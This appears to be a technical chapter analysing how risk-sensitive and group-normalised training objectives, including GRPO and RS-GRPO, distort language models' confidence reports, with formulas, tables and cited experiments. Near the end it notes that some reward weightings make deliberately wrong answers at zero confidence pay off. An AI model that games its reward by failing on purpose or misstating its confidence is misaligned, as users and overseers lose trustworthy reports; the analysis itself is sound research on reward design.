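*Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences* (Chambers, Healy and Lambert, 2019) proves the equivalent formula for any number of outcomes and any continuous strictly proper score. Anyone who knows α and the score can use it to calculate the belief directly from the report.

Under the log score, S₁ − S₀ is ln r − ln(1 − r), which is logit r itself. The equation becomes logit p = (1 + α) logit r, or

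odds of the report = (odds of the belief)^(1/(1+α)).

At α = 1, the reported odds are the square root of the believed odds. A belief of 0.9 has odds of 9, so the reported odds are 3 and the reported probability is 0.75.

Under the Brier score, S₁ − S₀ is r² − (1 − r)² = 2r − 1, so

logit p = logit r + α(2r − 1).

No simple formula gives r in terms of p, but the right-hand side rises with r, so a computer can find the solution by trial. The table shows the best reports for both scores.

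| Belief | Log, α = 1 | Log, α = 4 | Brier, α = 1 | Brier, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The best r is the share of right answers in a reweighted population, where each outcome counts in proportion to e^(−α × its score), so these reports are honest only in the sense that they match that population. Low scores count for more, and when r is above 0.5, wrong answers get the low scores.

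Chambers and colleagues describe the same report as a compromise. Let V(r) be the expected score of an honest reporter whose belief is r, which for the Brier score is −r(1 − r). The best report minimises

αV(r) + r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

The last two terms add up to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the report is from the belief and is zero when r = p. The first term is lowest at 0.5, where the score does not depend on the outcome. As α grows without limit, only the first term matters and every report goes to 0.5, as it does when only the worst score counts.

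The size of α means little without the scale of the scores, because only their product enters the equation. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying α by ten. Liu and Saona note that, for money, the coefficient likewise changes with the currency unit. For the Brier score and a small α, the shading is about αp(1 − p)(2p − 1). This is largest near a belief of 0.79, where it is roughly 0.1α, so at α = 0.1 no report moves by more than about one percentage point.

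Human forecasters are probably in this mild range when the stakes are low. Chambers and colleagues consider a person with α = 0.01 per dollar, which they call a conservative estimate, and a quadratic score that pays between $0 and $10. The report can then differ from the belief by at most about 10% of the belief. Steeper scores should make people shade their reports more. In a 1973 experiment that Bickel describes, Jensen and Peterson found that steeper scores did tend to lower the probability people gave to the most likely outcome, while the choice among three proper scores made little difference. These results don't limit α in training, where the developer chooses both the curve and the scale.

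### The point for being right becomes a stake

The extra point for a right answer, which is harmless to confidence reports under a plain expected total, changes the best report along a curve. With the reward x − (r − x)², a right answer earns 1 − (1 − r)² and a wrong one −r², so the difference is 2r and the exponential equation becomes

logit p = logit r + 2αr.

The rewards for right and wrong answers are now equal at r = 0 instead of r = 0.5, so risk aversion pulls every report toward 0. At α = 1, a model with a belief of 0.9 reports 0.69, compared with 0.82 without the point for a correct answer, and a model with a belief of 0.5 reports 0.34. A low report works as insurance because it gives up some reward when the answer is right and the total is already high, but avoids a penalty when the answer is wrong.

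Economists have seen this problem in experiments where people have a financial stake in the event they are predicting. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, used theory and experiments to study such stakes, along with larger payments and chances to hedge, and found complex distortions in the reported beliefs. In a language model, the distortion could be mistaken for good calibration, because this objective would make an overconfident model less overconfident at first. Its reported confidence would then keep falling below the honest level.

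### Which score distorts least

Every proper score causes some shading, but Chambers and colleagues prove that the quadratic score, which is the Brier score up to scale and an added constant, minimizes the worst-case misreporting. They measure misreporting by the factor by which the odds of the report differ from the odds of the belief, and the worst case is the largest such factor over all beliefs.

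Making scores a thousand times smaller removes almost all shading, but it also removes almost all the incentive to be accurate. To rule out this trivial solution, Chambers and colleagues consider only differentiable strictly proper scores under which a small error ε lowers a risk-neutral reporter's expected score by at least Lε², at every belief, for some fixed L > 0.

The slope identity gives a short proof. A small error ε lowers the expected score by about ½wε², so the condition requires w ≥ 2L everywhere. The gap between logit p and logit r is α(S₁ − S₀), and S₁ − S₀ rises with r at the rate w(1 − r) + wr = w. It therefore rises by at least 2L between r = 0 and r = 1, so it must be at least L away from zero at one end. This makes the worst-case factor at least e^(αL). To achieve that minimum, w must equal 2L everywhere and S₁ − S₀ must run from −L to L, which gives the score −L(r − x)²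 plus a constant. For the Brier score L is 1, so at α = 1 the odds are wrong by at most a factor of e, about 2.7. Under the log score the factor has no upper limit.

Bickel concludes that the log score is usually the least distorted under exponential utility. This seems to be the opposite conclusion because Bickel scales the scores differently, so that both give the same reward for full confidence in the right answer and the same reward for a report of 0.5. This multiplies the Brier score by 4 and the log score by only 1.44. At α = 1, a belief of 0.9 then becomes a report of 0.71 under the log score and 0.68 under the Brier score. The Brier score does better only for beliefs close to 0 or 1. If the two scores instead meet the condition of Chambers and colleagues with the same L, the original log score has to be halved, and the reports are 0.81 under the log score and 0.82 under the Brier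 score.

The second comparison seems more relevant for training, because a model learns from differences in score between nearby reports, and the condition guarantees a minimum difference at every belief. A reward such as Beta(8,8), which puts almost no weight at low probabilities, fails the condition.

### Sums and averages now differ

With n independent items, the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values:

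E[e^(−αT)] = E[e^(−αS(r₁, x₁))] × … × E[e^(−αS(rₙ, xₙ))].

Each report appears in only one factor, and all the factors are positive. Maximising −E[e^(−αT)] therefore means minimising each factor separately, which is the single-item problem. Each item gets the same reporting map, regardless of how many items are in the set or the probabilities the model assigns to the others. Applying the curve to each item's score before adding up the results gives the same map.

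If the developer applies the curve to the average instead, the objective contains αT/n, so α/n replaces α for each item. With α = 4, the Brier score and a belief of 0.9, the best report is 0.68 for one item, 0.82 for an average over 4 items and 0.897 for an average over 100. Dividing by n didn't change the best report when the objective was the expected total, but along a curve it can remove almost all of the shading. The incentive therefore depends on the number of items averaged, which may be just a batch size chosen to fit the hardware. Cutting that number from 100 to 25 makes the effective α four times as large.

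Only straight lines and exponentials make an item's map independent of how the rest of the set turns out. For any other curve, the level of the total matters. Suppose a developer squares the total Brier loss in order to penalise bad runs, so that U(t) = −t² for totals at or below zero. The slope of this curve is proportional to the total loss. If the other items are independent and have an expected combined loss of R, the condition for the best report is

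r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × (R + (1 − r)²) / (R + r²).

With a single item, R is zero and the reported odds are the cube root of the true odds, so a model with a belief of 0.9 reports 0.675. With 99 other items at an average loss of 0.1875 each, R is about 18.6 and the model reports 0.896, so the squaring hardly matters. But if the model improves until the total loss on the other items falls to 1, it reports 0.84 for the same belief. The distortion therefore grows as the model improves under the same objective.

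Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that under an exponential curve, adding a constant to the score leaves reports unchanged, but multiplying the score by a constant changes them. The reverse is true for power curves such as the square root.

### Curves that reward risk

When α is negative, the curve becomes U(t) = e^(−αt), which bends upward, and the equations above still describe the best report as long as α is not too far below zero. At α = −0.5, the exponent 1/(1 + α) in the log-score formula is 2, so the reported odds are the square of the true odds. A belief of 0.75 (odds of 3) is reported as 0.9 (odds of 9), and a belief of 0.9 is reported as 0.988 (odds of 81).

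At α = −1 the formula breaks down. The objective for one item is then

p e^(ln r) + (1 − p) e^(ln(1 − r)) = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r),

a straight line in r with slope 2p − 1. The best report is 1 for any belief above 0.5 and 0 for any belief below it. For α below −1 the objective is pr^k + (1 − p)(1 − r)^k with k = −α greater than 1. This function curves upward, so its highest point is again at one end. A belief of 0.51 and a belief of 0.99 both produce a report of 1, and nobody can tell them apart afterwards.

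A developer could arrive at α = −1 without intending to favor risk. The exponential of a log score is the probability that the report gave to what actually happened, and averaging those probabilities instead of their logarithms is the case α = −1. Although the two averages look similar, switching from logarithms to probabilities means rewarding certainty instead of honest reports.

The Brier score is more robust. At α = −0.5, a belief of 0.9 is reported as 0.93. In the equation logit p = logit r + α(2r − 1), the right-hand side has slope 1/(r(1 − r)) + 2α, which is always positive for α above −2, so the report rises continuously with the belief. When α is below −2, the report jumps at a belief of 0.5. At α = −4, a belief just above 0.5 is reported as 0.98 and a belief just below it as 0.02. Different beliefs still get different reports in principle, but the reports for all beliefs from 0.5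 to 1 fall between 0.98 and 1, so a model that states whole percentages has only three values for them.

### A higher belief never gets a lower report

Despite these distortions, none of the curves so far has reversed the order of two beliefs. The same is true of any increasing U, smooth or not, as long as the items are independent.

Fix the reports on all other items and let V(s) be the expected value of U(s + the rest of the total). Because U is increasing, V is too. Now compare two possible reports on one item, a lower r and a higher r′. The advantage of the higher one is

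p[V(S₁(r′)) − V(S₁(r))] + (1 − p)[V(S₀(r′)) − V(S₀(r))].

The first bracket is positive or zero because a higher report earns more if the answer is right, and the second is negative or zero because a higher report earns less if the answer is wrong. Raising p puts more weight on the first and less on the second, so the advantage of the higher report never shrinks. If r′ is at least as good as r at one belief, it is at least as good at every higher belief, so the best report never falls as the belief rises. When several reports tie for best, the model can always choose among them so that this still holds.

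The proof allows flat stretches, such as the one at α ≤ −1, where many beliefs lead to the same report. For smooth risk-averse curves, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that the map from belief to report is continuous and has no flat stretches.

The argument compares two beliefs about the same item, but a swap extends it to two items in the same set. Suppose the model believes item A is likelier to be right than item B but gives A the lower report. If both answers are right or both are wrong, swapping the two reports does not change the total. If only A is right, the swap raises the total, and if only B is right, it lowers the total between the same two values. Because the items are independent and the model has a higher belief in A, "only A right" is the more probable of these two cases. The swap therefore raises the expected value of any strictly increasing U, so the original reports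 were not the best ones. This means a reader can trust the order of the reports, but not their values.

That guarantee covers reports of a single probability per item. If a model spreads its confidence over three or more possible answers, a higher belief still gets a higher report within each question, but not always across questions. In an example from Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, a model scored with the log rule at α = 1 has beliefs of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65. It reports their square roots, rescaled to sum to 1, which are 0.35, 0.14 and 0.51. On another question, a model that considers three answers equally likely reports 0.33 for each. An answer with a belief of 0.3 therefore gets a higher report than one with a belief of 0.33. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that someone who treats such reports as the model's actual beliefs can end up preferring the worse of two gambles.

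### Items that succeed and fail together

When outcomes are correlated, an expected total still rewards honest reports, but a curved one responds to the correlation. The rest of the total now tends to be different when this item is right than when it is wrong. Under the exponential curve this adds one term to the equation:

logit p + ln(M₁/M₀) = logit r + α(S₁(r) − S₀(r)),

where M₁ is the expected value of e^(−α × rest of the total) when this item is right, and M₀ is the same quantity when it is wrong. If success on this item goes with high scores elsewhere, M₁ is smaller than M₀ for positive α, and the report falls further. An error here would come at a time when the total is already low, which is where a risk-averse curve is steepest.

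Two items may always be right or wrong together, perhaps because they depend on the same fact. If both get the same report, the total is twice one item's score, so the pair behaves like a single item with α doubled. With a belief of 0.9 in each item, under the log score at α = 1, the reported odds are the cube root of 9 and each report is 0.675, compared with 0.75 for independent items.

Correlation between items also undoes the protection that averaging gives. For an average over 100 independent items with α = 1, a model that believes 0.9 reports 0.898 under the log score. If the 100 items fall into ten groups of ten that succeed or fail together, the effective α is 0.1 and the report is 0.88. If all 100 move together, the report is 0.75, the same as for a single item. Benchmarks with many variants of one question, or training batches with several answers to the same question, could have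 far fewer independent items than their size suggests.

Here too, reports can rank items differently from beliefs. Suppose a set contains the correlated pair, each with a belief of 0.9, and an independent item with a belief of 0.85. At α = 1 under the log score, the independent item gets a report of 0.70, while each item in the pair gets 0.675. The proof for a single item still works if its belief changes but the distribution of the rest of the total, given a right or a wrong answer on that item, stays the same. Between items with different correlations, however, a lower report may reflect a lower belief or only a stronger tendency to be wrong when other items are wrong.

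## Risk-sensitive objectives and group normalisation in reinforcement learning

The curves so far applied to a total over many questions. Reinforcement learning also combines scores among several responses to the same question, and two techniques from training models on mathematics reshape those scores. One applies an exponential curve within each group of responses, and the other divides each reward by the group's standard deviation. Neither was designed for confidence reports, but the second is part of a very common training algorithm, and in experiments it has driven reports almost to 0 and 1.

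### Comparing each response with its group

Most reinforcement learning for language models follows a policy gradient. The model samples a response, and the training step makes that response more or less likely in proportion to its *advantage*, which measures how much better it scored than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead uses the mean reward of a group of G responses to the same question.

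*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with five responses to a mathematics problem, three of them right. The mean reward is 0.6, so a right response is 0.4 above the mean and a wrong one 0.6 below it. Standard GRPO then divides these differences by the standard deviation, 0.49, to give advantages of +0.82 and −1.22. If only one response in five is right, its advantage is 0.8 before the division and 2.0 after it. The division puts questions with different reward ranges on a common scale, and Ma and colleagues cite this reduced sensitivity to scale as one reason for GRPO's popularity.

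Subtracting the group's mean reward does not change which confidence report is best. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that for a group of G responses, the expected advantage after subtraction is (G − 1)/G times the true advantage. The factor is below 1 because the mean includes each response's own reward, and it shrinks every step by the same proportion. Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to analyse, because the standard deviation depends on the outcome as well as on the reports.

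### An objective between the mean and the maximum

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the expected reward on each question with

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where R is the reward of a sampled response and the expected value runs over the responses to that question. As β approaches 0 the objective becomes the ordinary average reward. For large positive β it approaches the highest reward in the group, and for large negative β the lowest. Their algorithm, RS-GRPO, changes only the advantage, which becomes

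(1/β) × (exp(βR) / the group's mean of exp(βR) − 1),

and it leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

Jiang and colleagues designed their risk-sensitive objective to improve *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is right. Ordinary training often raises pass@1, the accuracy of a single response, while pass@k stagnates or falls, because a pretrained model's responses already cluster around a few solutions and training narrows them further. In a toy problem with 100 options, the model started near an option with a reward of 0.6, while the best option had a reward of 1. It stayed at 0.6 under ordinary training but found the best option under the risk-sensitive objective when β was 4 or more.

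They then trained five models on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@32 rose from 45.3% with GRPO to 48.3% and pass@1 from 26.6% to 28.6%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, pass@32 rose from 37.5% to 42.0% and pass@1 stayed at about 21%. They recommend β = 2 as the best compromise. For two of the models, RS-GRPO still scored below the untrained model at high k, though by less than GRPO did.

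With rewards of 1 and 0, the objective for a question with accuracy p is (1/β) log(1 + p(e^β − 1)). This always rises with p, so the best answer is the same as before, but the weight of each question changes. At β = 2, the only right response among five has an advantage of 1.12 instead of 0.8. If four of the five are right, each of those four has an advantage of 0.10 instead of 0.2. Hard questions therefore gain weight, which is the purpose of the method. Many other pass@k methods go further and stop training on a question once enough of its samples are right.

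*CurveRL* (2026) treats the exponential objective as one of several possible utilities and argues that none is preferable without a specific design goal. If the goal is honest confidence, the effect of β depends on whether the responses in a group share an outcome, a question that does not arise in mathematics training.

### When each response has its own outcome

Suppose the model writes an answer and a confidence, and different samples contain different answers, some right and some wrong. Its belief in each is p. If it always reports r under the log score, then

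E[exp(βR)] = p r^β + (1 − p)(1 − r)^β.

Taking the logarithm and dividing by β doesn't change which report is best, so this is exponential utility with α = −β. Reports are exaggerated according to the odds-power formula when β is below 1, and go to 0 or 1 when β is 1 or more. The recommended value, β = 2, is well inside the range where reports go to 0 or 1.

The Brier score with the extra point for a right answer, as Damani and colleagues use it, does little better. With α = −β, the equation for that reward becomes

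logit r = logit p + 2βr.

At β = 2, a belief of 0.5 becomes a report of 0.98, and even a belief of 0.15 becomes 0.83. The extra point was a reason to report low under risk aversion, but here it is a reason to report high, because a high report raises the reward in exactly the cases where it is already large.

### When all responses share one outcome

In forecasting, the event happens or it doesn't, and every sampled forecast of it gets scored on the same outcome. The expected value over outcomes then sits outside the logarithm, and the objective under the log score is

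p × (1/β) log E[r^β] + (1 − p) × (1/β) log E[(1 − r)^β],

where the inner expected values run over the reports the model might sample. Let m be the average report. For β below 1, including negative values, (1/β) log E[r^β] is never more than log m, because a power mean with an exponent below 1 cannot exceed the ordinary mean. The same holds for 1 − r. The objective is therefore at most

p log m + (1 − p) log(1 − m),

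which is highest at m = p. The model reaches that bound by reporting p every time, so the honest report is still the best one.

Above β = 1, the best policy changes abruptly to reporting 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. For any r between 0 and 1, r^β is then at most r, so E[r^β] is at most m, with equality only if every report is 0 or 1. The objective is therefore at most 1/β times the expression above. With a belief of 0.75 and β = 2, this policy scores −0.28, compared with −0.56 for honest reports. At β = 1 exactly, any mixture of reports that averages p does equally well.

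A single report from such a policy is of little use. Events it reports as certain happen 75% of the time, and so do events it reports as impossible. The belief can be recovered only by averaging many samples. Rewarding the best of k forecasts also favors disagreement among them. If the belief is 0.5 and only the better of two Brier scores counts, two honest reports score −0.25, while two reports drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 score −0.167 on average. This diversity is useful for mathematics answers, where a checker can pick out the right one, but nobody can tell which forecast was best until the event is over.

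Real sets of questions often lie between the two cases. A model may answer some questions the same way every time and others differently from sample to sample, without being able to tell which is which. The table shows the best single confidence to report under the log score at β = 0.5, for four mixtures in which 75% of all answers are right.

| How often samples are right | Best report |
|---|---|
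| 75% of the time on every question | 0.90 |
| 90% on half the questions, 60% on the rest | 0.88 |
| 100% on half the questions, 50% on the rest | 0.85 |
| Always on three quarters, never on the rest | 0.75 |

In the first row, the samples have separate outcomes, and in the last, they share one. The exaggeration disappears as the samples come to agree, although the model's overall accuracy and belief are the same in every row.

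All of these results assume large groups, because RS-GRPO estimates E[exp(βR)] from the responses it samples. No published experiment appears to have tested them by training confidence reports with RS-GRPO or a similar objective, although RS-GRPO is already used to train models on mathematics.

### What dividing by the spread does

Group normalisation, by contrast, has a well-documented effect on confidence. A group of two forecasts, the smallest possible, shows how this effect arises. A model believes that an event has a probability of 0.7 and samples the forecasts 0.7 and 0.9, which are scored with the Brier score.

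| | Forecast 0.7 | Forecast 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the event happens | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Score if it does not | −0.49 | −0.81 |
| Expected score | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Normalised advantage if it happens | −1 | +1 |
| Normalised advantage if it does not | +1 | −1 |
| Expected normalised advantage | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The honest forecast has the better expected score because the bold one scores 0.32 lower when it is wrong and only 0.08 higher when it is right. Normalisation turns both differences into two units, so only the frequency of the two outcomes matters, and the bold forecast is favoured because the event happens more often than not. In a group of two, under any strictly proper rule, the higher forecast has an expected advantage of exactly 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the event, however far apart the forecasts are.

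Larger groups behave in a similar way once the reports cluster. Suppose they lie close to r with a small standard deviation s. By the slope identity, the rewards have a standard deviation of about w(r)(1 − r)s if the event happens and w(r)rs if it doesn't. Bereket and Leskovec show that in large groups the division weights the first outcome by 1/σ₁ and the second by 1/σ₀, where σ₁ and σ₀ are those two standard deviations. The training step therefore points toward the best report for a different belief, whose odds are

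p/(1 − p) × σ₀/σ₁ = p/(1 − p) × r/(1 − r).

The weight w cancels, so the result is the same for every smooth strictly proper rule. The effective odds are the true odds times the odds the model currently reports.

When a model honestly reports its belief of 0.7, its reported odds are 7/3. The effective odds are then (7/3)², about 5.4, which makes the target report 0.845. Once the model reports 0.845, the target rises to 0.927, and then to 0.967. Each round multiplies the odds by another 7/3, so the reports keep rising until they reach the highest value available. Starting from an overconfident report of 0.9 doesn't help, since the target is then 0.955. For beliefs below 0.5, the reports move toward 0 in the same way. For a belief of exactly 0.5, the target always equals the current report, so training doesn't push the report in either direction.

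The exponential curve produced this same incentive at α = −1 under the log score, where it made the score linear. Dividing by the standard deviation produces it by removing the ratio between potential loss and potential gain that makes a score proper. The division also removes any correction that a developer builds into the reward. For example, counting wrong answers twice would normally lower every report, but in a group with one shared outcome it doubles both the rewards and their standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same.

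Most implementations add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A large enough ε would also protect honest reporting, because the two weights become equal when ε is much larger than the spread, but the values used in practice are far too small. A typical ε is 0.000001, while the standard deviation among 16 reports in whole percentages is either zero, in which case the group has no effect, or at least 0.0024.

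The distortion is weaker while reports are widely scattered. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and the target is the true belief. Training can therefore approach the honest report at first and then move past it. Bereket and Leskovec found this sequence when they simulated the log score with a true probability of 0.7. The advantages were almost correct when reports were evenly spread, favored overconfident reports once the spread had narrowed around 0.7, and favored them more strongly when the policy was already overconfident.

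In an appendix they repeat the simulation with the Brier score and find a similar pattern. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a target of 0.79 instead of 0.7 under the Brier score for the middle distribution in their simulation, where reports average about 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.15. They conjecture overconfidence for other strictly proper rules but don't prove it. The cancellation of w proves the conjecture for tightly clustered reports. For scattered reports the size of the tilt depends on the rule, so the conjecture is not settled in general.

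### From simulated data to gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec tested the effect in two settings, both with a log-score reward and a shared outcome. The first used 10,000 simulated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, and each category's true probability was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they used a small table that learned, for each category, how often to state each of 99 probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. Nothing in this setup prevented the table from learning the honest report.

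In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted the results of a CRISPR screen, which reduces the activity of genes one at a time in living cells and measures what changes. The model stated the probability, from 1% to 99%, that suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The test used genes absent from training. The experiment compared training with standard GRPO, GRPO without the division, PPO, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group and does not divide.

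| Algorithm | ECE, simulated | AUROC, simulated | ECE, CRISPR | AUROC, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case has a higher report than a randomly chosen "no" case. It fell because the reports collapsed onto two values and no longer ranked cases within each half. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 differed by only about a percentage point across the four algorithms, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

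On the simulated data, GRPO reported 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it. The more likely outcome happened in 75.1% of cases and the model gave it 99%, which exactly accounts for the error of 0.239. The result was the same with one or ten training steps per batch of samples, and with loose or tight limits on how far each step could move the model. The only plausible cause is therefore GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's scores.

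In the CRISPR experiment, Bereket and Leskovec used the checkpoint with the best validation reward for the three calibrated algorithms. For GRPO they used the same point in training, although its validation reward had begun to fall much earlier, because they wanted to know where it converges. Stopping GRPO earlier would presumably have given an error smaller than 0.292. But early stopping only halts the growth of overconfidence at an arbitrary point, and it requires a held-out measure of the score.

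### More than two possible outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to questions with any number of possible outcomes. They train an agent that searches dated news articles and then gives a probability to each outcome. Let q(k) be the model's belief in outcome k, and σₖ the standard deviation of the rewards across reports when k happens. In large groups, the division moves the target from q to

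q̃(k) = [q(k)/(σₖ + ε)] / Σⱼ [q(j)/(σⱼ + ε)].

The target matches the belief only if every σₖ is the same. If likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations, the target is more confident than the belief, as in the feedback above. With beliefs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and reports scattered slightly in all directions around them, the Brier score gives a target of about 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.

But Ye and colleagues point out that the tilt can also flatten a forecast or move probability between outcomes. Suppose the beliefs are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the sampled reports differ only in how much they give to the favorite, with the remainder split evenly. The score then effectively depends only on whether the favorite wins, and it loses more often than not. The standard deviation is 1.5 times as large when the favorite wins as when it loses, so the target for the favorite is 0.31, below the targets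 for the other two outcomes. A model trained this way would be underconfident about its favorites on questions without a clear leader and overconfident on questions with one, so no single correction applied afterwards could fix both.

Their experiment compared training GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, using either a Brier reward or a log reward. Each run had 3,188 test forecasts on 230 events. The Brier scores below add up the squared errors over all outcomes, so they run from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Higher log scores are better.

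| Training reward | Brier, with division | Brier, without | Log score, with division | Log score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | −2.005 | −1.515 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | −2.127 | −1.542 |

The untrained model scored 0.731 in the main evaluation, and assigning equal probability to every outcome scored 0.771. Training with the division therefore seems to have made the forecasts worse. The accuracy of the top choice did not differ significantly in either pair.

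Invalid forecasts, which received the worst possible score, explain part of the gap for the Brier reward. There were 121 with the division and 3 without it, and leaving them out narrows the gap from 0.09 to about 0.04. For the log reward, the number of invalid forecasts was about the same either way and the gap stays at 0.09 without them, so that comparison is cleaner evidence. Among valid forecasts, nearly all of the damage was to calibration rather than to the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. The distortion in these runs was overconfidence, although the formula also allows underconfidence.

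The formula describes a single training step for forecasts that all rest on the same evidence. In practice, each sampled agent runs its own searches, so the forecasts in a group reflect several beliefs. The experiment suggests that the effect still occurs under these conditions, but the theory does not prove it.

### Groups with mixed outcomes

When each response contains its own answer, a group usually includes both right and wrong answers. The standard deviation of the group's scores then comes mostly from the difference between right and wrong, and it barely changes with whether any one response is right. Dividing by it changes the question's weight but has little effect on which confidence is best to report.

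The exception is a group in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, since it effectively has one outcome. If eight independent answers each have a 0.9 probability of being right, all eight are right in 43% of groups and all wrong in about one in 100 million. When every answer is right, the rewards differ only because the reports do. Reports of 0.88 and 0.92 then differ by 0.008 in Brier score, while a right and a wrong answer at 0.9 differ by 1.8 when the reward includes the extra point. The division brings the first difference to the same scale as the second, favouring the higher report. This pushes reports up when the belief is near 1 and down when it is near 0. With a belief of 0.7 and groups of 16, every answer is right in only 0.3% of groups, so the effect is slight.

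This fits the reasoning in *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which drops the division because it can magnify small differences in a continuous reward such as the Brier score and make confidence updates unstable or extreme. Tan and colleagues also trained without the division, so their results on deliberate failure reflect the rewards themselves and not this side effect.

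Other group statistics can enter the reward as well. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to state their chance of completing a task and scores each attempt on its own outcome. One version of its reward weights successes and failures so that both contribute equally within a group. If a share Y of the attempts succeed, each success has weight 0.5/Y and each failure 0.5/(1 − Y). In a large group, the odds of the best report are then

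p/(1 − p) × (1 − Y)/Y.

An agent whose belief equals the group's success rate should report 0.5, whether that rate is 10% or 90%. If the agent's belief is 0.9 and 75% of the group's attempts succeed, the best report is 0.75. The report shows how an attempt compares with others at the same task, and a user who doesn't know the group's success rate cannot convert it back into a probability.

The same paper adds a term to stop confidence from collapsing onto 0 or 1. For a report r the term is 4r(1 − r), which is highest at 0.5. If the Brier score has weight 1 and this term has weight v, the best report for a belief p is (p + 2v)/(1 + 4v). At v = 0.1, a belief of 0.9 becomes a report of 0.79. The term prevents collapse by pulling every report toward 0.5, but the paper reports that confidence then ranks the attempts somewhat less well.

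### The cost of removing the division

Removing the division restores the honest optimum, but when a reward has several parts, it can stop a model from learning one of them. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the correct format 76% of the time under standard GRPO and 0% without the division. Its accuracy on the calls was only slightly lower without the division, at 29.3% against 30.2%. The paper did not test confidence reports, and the failure is not inevitable, since the models of Ye and colleagues kept their format without the division.

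*GDPO* instead normalises each reward separately before adding them up. This would be a poor remedy for confidence training. In groups where every answer has the same outcome, the confidence score is still divided by its own standard deviation, so the feedback remains. In groups with mixed outcomes, separate scaling also changes how much the Brier score counts relative to correctness. If all reports are close to the belief p, correctness has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), and the Brier score has |2p − 1| times that. Scaling both to the same standard deviation multiplies the relative weight of the Brier score by 1/|2p − 1|, which is 2 at a belief of 0.75 and 5 at 0.6.

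Tan and colleagues showed that a Brier weight above 1 can make deliberate failure pay. Here, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has a positive advantage whenever

(1 − p)/|2p − 1| > 1,

which is true for every belief between 0 and 2/3. A reward that was safe before the scaling would then favor giving up on any question the model expects to get right less than two thirds of the time.

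## Worst-case aggregates

Developers who worry about rare, serious errors may train or grade a model on its worst results instead of its average. "Worst" can mean the worse outcome of a single item, the lowest score in a set, the average of the lowest-scoring fraction, or the average score of the worst-scoring group. Each leads to a different mapping from the model's actual confidence to the confidence it reports, and only the worst-group average can keep honest reports optimal for every kind of item.

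### The worst outcome of one item

Suppose the objective for an item is the lower of its two possible scores, S₁(r) for a right answer and S₀(r) for a wrong one. Raising the report r raises S₁ and lowers S₀, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, which is at r = 0.5 for the Brier and log scores. The belief p does not appear in the calculation, so the best report is the same for every belief.

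Chambers and colleagues prove in general that a reporter who cares only about the worst outcome chooses the report p that minimizes V(p), the expected score of an honest report. The score at that report is the same whatever happens. For the Brier score, V(p) = −p(1 − p), which is lowest at 0.5. If the reward also includes a point for a right answer, V(p) = p², which is lowest at 0. A model trained on the worst outcome of that reward would report 0 on every question.

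### The lowest score in a set

Now suppose a model answers n questions and the objective is the expected value of the lowest of the n scores. Let every belief be p, let the outcomes be independent, and let the model give the same report r, at least 0.5, to every item. The lowest score is S₁(r) if all the answers are right and S₀(r) otherwise, so the objective is

pⁿS₁(r) + (1 − pⁿ)S₀(r).

This is the expected score of a single item with belief pⁿ, so for a belief above 0.5, the best report is the larger of 0.5 and pⁿ. With five items and a belief of 0.9, the best report is 0.59. Under the Brier score, it gives an expected minimum of −0.242, compared with −0.250 for reporting 0.5 and −0.338 for honestly reporting 0.9. With seven items and the same belief, the best report is 0.5. With 100 items, it is 0.5 unless the belief exceeds 0.993.

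When the aggregate is the minimum per-question score, a model can do best by reporting equal confidence in items even if its beliefs about them differ. Suppose all reports are above 0.5 and one is higher than the rest. If that answer is right, the extra confidence gains nothing, because an item with a lower report scores worse. If it is wrong, it gets the lowest score in the set. The model therefore does better by lowering the highest report until it ties with the others. For two items with beliefs of 0.99 and 0.7, both reports are 0.69. The minimum never reverses the order of two beliefs, but it removes every difference in reported confidence between items that the model expects to get right.

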